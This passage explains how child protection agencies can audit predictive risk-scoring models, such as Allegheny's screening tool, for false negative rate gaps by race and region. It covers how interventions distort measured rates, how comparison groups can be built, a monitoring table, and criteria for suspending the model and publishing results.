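Suppose 100 people would have the event without help and the model flags 50 of them, so its false negative rate is 50%. If help prevents the event for half of the flagged people, 25 of them still have it, along with the 50 people the model missed. An auditor then counts 50 misses among 75 cases and reports a rate of 67%, although the model flagged the same people.

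If help prevents a share *e* of the flagged cases, the measured rate is

measured FNR = FNR / [FNR + (1 − FNR) × (1 − e)]

This can make the auditor report a gap between regions where none exists. If another region also has a false negative rate of 50% but its help prevents nothing, the auditor reports 50% there and 67% in the region with the better service. The same can happen between races if the help works better for one of them.

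Refitting the model on these records makes the problem worse. People who would have a 50% risk without help now have the event only 25% of the time, so the new model scores them at 25%. With a cut-off of 50%, it no longer flags them. They lose the help, and their risk returns to 50%.

A flag can also push the measured false negative rate down. If scores lead to more foster care placements, as in Northampton, an auditor who treats placements as cases will count more cases as caught even if the model has identified nobody new. In child protection, flags can prevent some placements and cause others, so an auditor can't tell from placement records alone whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

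### Finding out what would have happened

An agency can create a comparison group by scoring everyone but hiding the scores from staff for a randomly chosen group, as the Colorado county did. The scores don't affect how that group is treated, so an auditor can apply the cut-off to them and count the false negatives. The group still gets the agency's ordinary service, so the result shows how the model would perform when people get that service, not when they get no help.

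The comparison also shows what share of cases the help prevents. If the help halves the number of cases among flagged people, the auditor can divide the 25 recorded cases in the example by 0.5 to recover the original 50. The auditor should make this correction separately for each race and region with enough cases.

Withholding scores is hard to justify once an agency knows that using them protects people. It is easier to justify while the benefit is uncertain, or when the agency has too few places and can choose by lottery among people with similar scores.

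The trial should also keep each family in the same group. The Colorado researchers assigned households by mother and kept the assignment if someone reported the family again. According to Grimon and Mills, another trial assigned teams by day, so families referred more than once could switch groups and became more likely to meet a team that could see the score.

An agency with 20 offices can stagger the start by drawing lots and introducing the model in five offices every six months. The offices still waiting are the comparison group. Drawing lots matters because offices that volunteer to go first may already be better run. This schedule works for a six-month outcome, but with a two-year outcome, every office would be using the model before the first results were complete.

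Administrative accidents sometimes create a comparison group. In one large county in the western United States, a technical limit meant that screening teams could see scores only in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared morning and afternoon decisions using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When teams could see scores, they investigated fewer low-risk referrals, but their decisions about higher-risk ones didn't change. The effect was small and faded over time, so an agency that evaluated only the first few months would have overestimated it.

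An auditor can run the model on cases from before its launch, whose outcomes it can't have affected. Allegheny has scores for referrals back to January 2013, more than three years before staff saw any. This gives a clean baseline if the cases were held out of training and the inputs are as they stood on the day of the referral, but the baseline becomes less useful as the population and the agency's practice change.

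### A monitoring plan by race and region

If a model predicts an event within two years, the full false negative rate for people scored in January 2027 won't be available until January 2029. An agency therefore also needs quicker checks for warning signs that appear before the outcomes do. The thresholds below are suggested starting points, and each agency should adjust them to its own numbers before the launch.

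| What to check for each race and region | How often | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| People without a score, and the share flagged | Monthly | More than 2% have no score, or the share flagged is a quarter above or below its level at launch |
| How often staff act on flags, and on cases without one | Quarterly | A difference of 10 points between groups with similar scores |
| Missed cases within six months, whole process | Quarterly | A gap above the agreed limit in two quarters in a row |
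| False negative rates for the model and the whole process, with intervals | Yearly | A gap above the agreed limit whose interval excludes zero |
| Number of cases that help prevented or a flag caused | Yearly, if there is a comparison group | A difference between groups large enough to change the conclusion |

Testing three races in each of 19 offices every quarter at the 5% level would produce about 11 false alarms a year. Requiring a significant result two quarters in a row would reduce that to less than one, if the quarters are independent. Small offices should combine data from several quarters.

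Any change to the model, its inputs, the outcome label, the cut-off or a default should also trigger a review, before the change takes effect if possible. Allegheny replaced its original model in November 2018 and updated the replacement two months later because the available data had changed. An average over that period would mix results from different models. A new law, a reorganization or high staff turnover can change the process just as much, even if the model stays the same.

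**When to suspend the model.** The agency should stop showing scores immediately if it finds that the software is miscalculating them or has lost an important source of data, and the agency can't identify the people affected. It should also suspend the model for any group whose scores are clearly too low if nobody can correct them within a short, fixed period, such as three months.

A gap alone is a weaker reason to suspend the model, because staff will still miss people without it. In Allegheny, a larger share of Black referrals ended as missed cases before the model was introduced than after. The agency should compare the group's false negative rate under the model with the best estimate of its rate under the fallback process, and suspend the model if the fallback would serve the group better.

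The agency can also suspend one part of the process. A default that recommends closing low-scoring cases should usually be suspended first, since it steers staff away from the people the model is most likely to miss. A default to investigate high scores may be worth keeping in the meantime, unless wrongful investigations are the main problem. Before the launch, the agency should name someone other than the model's developer who can make these decisions.

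**What to publish.** At least once a year, the agency should publish:

- the four counts for each race and region, for the model alone and for the whole process, combining years or areas where small numbers could identify someone
- the number of people with no score or no recorded race
- how often staff overrode flags and defaults
- the dates of every change to the model, cut-offs and rules
- any review or suspension, with the reason and the result
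- who carried out each evaluation, and their ties to the agency and the developer

Allegheny County has done part of this. Its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) summarizes the findings and points readers to the full technical report, a draft of which two peer reviewers commented on. Researchers can also ask the county for the data behind the newer study. In the Colorado trial, the full list of possible inputs is public, but an agreement between the developers and the county keeps secret which of them the model uses. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a change in one office's records is likely to affect its scores, so the agency has to run that check itself and publish the result.
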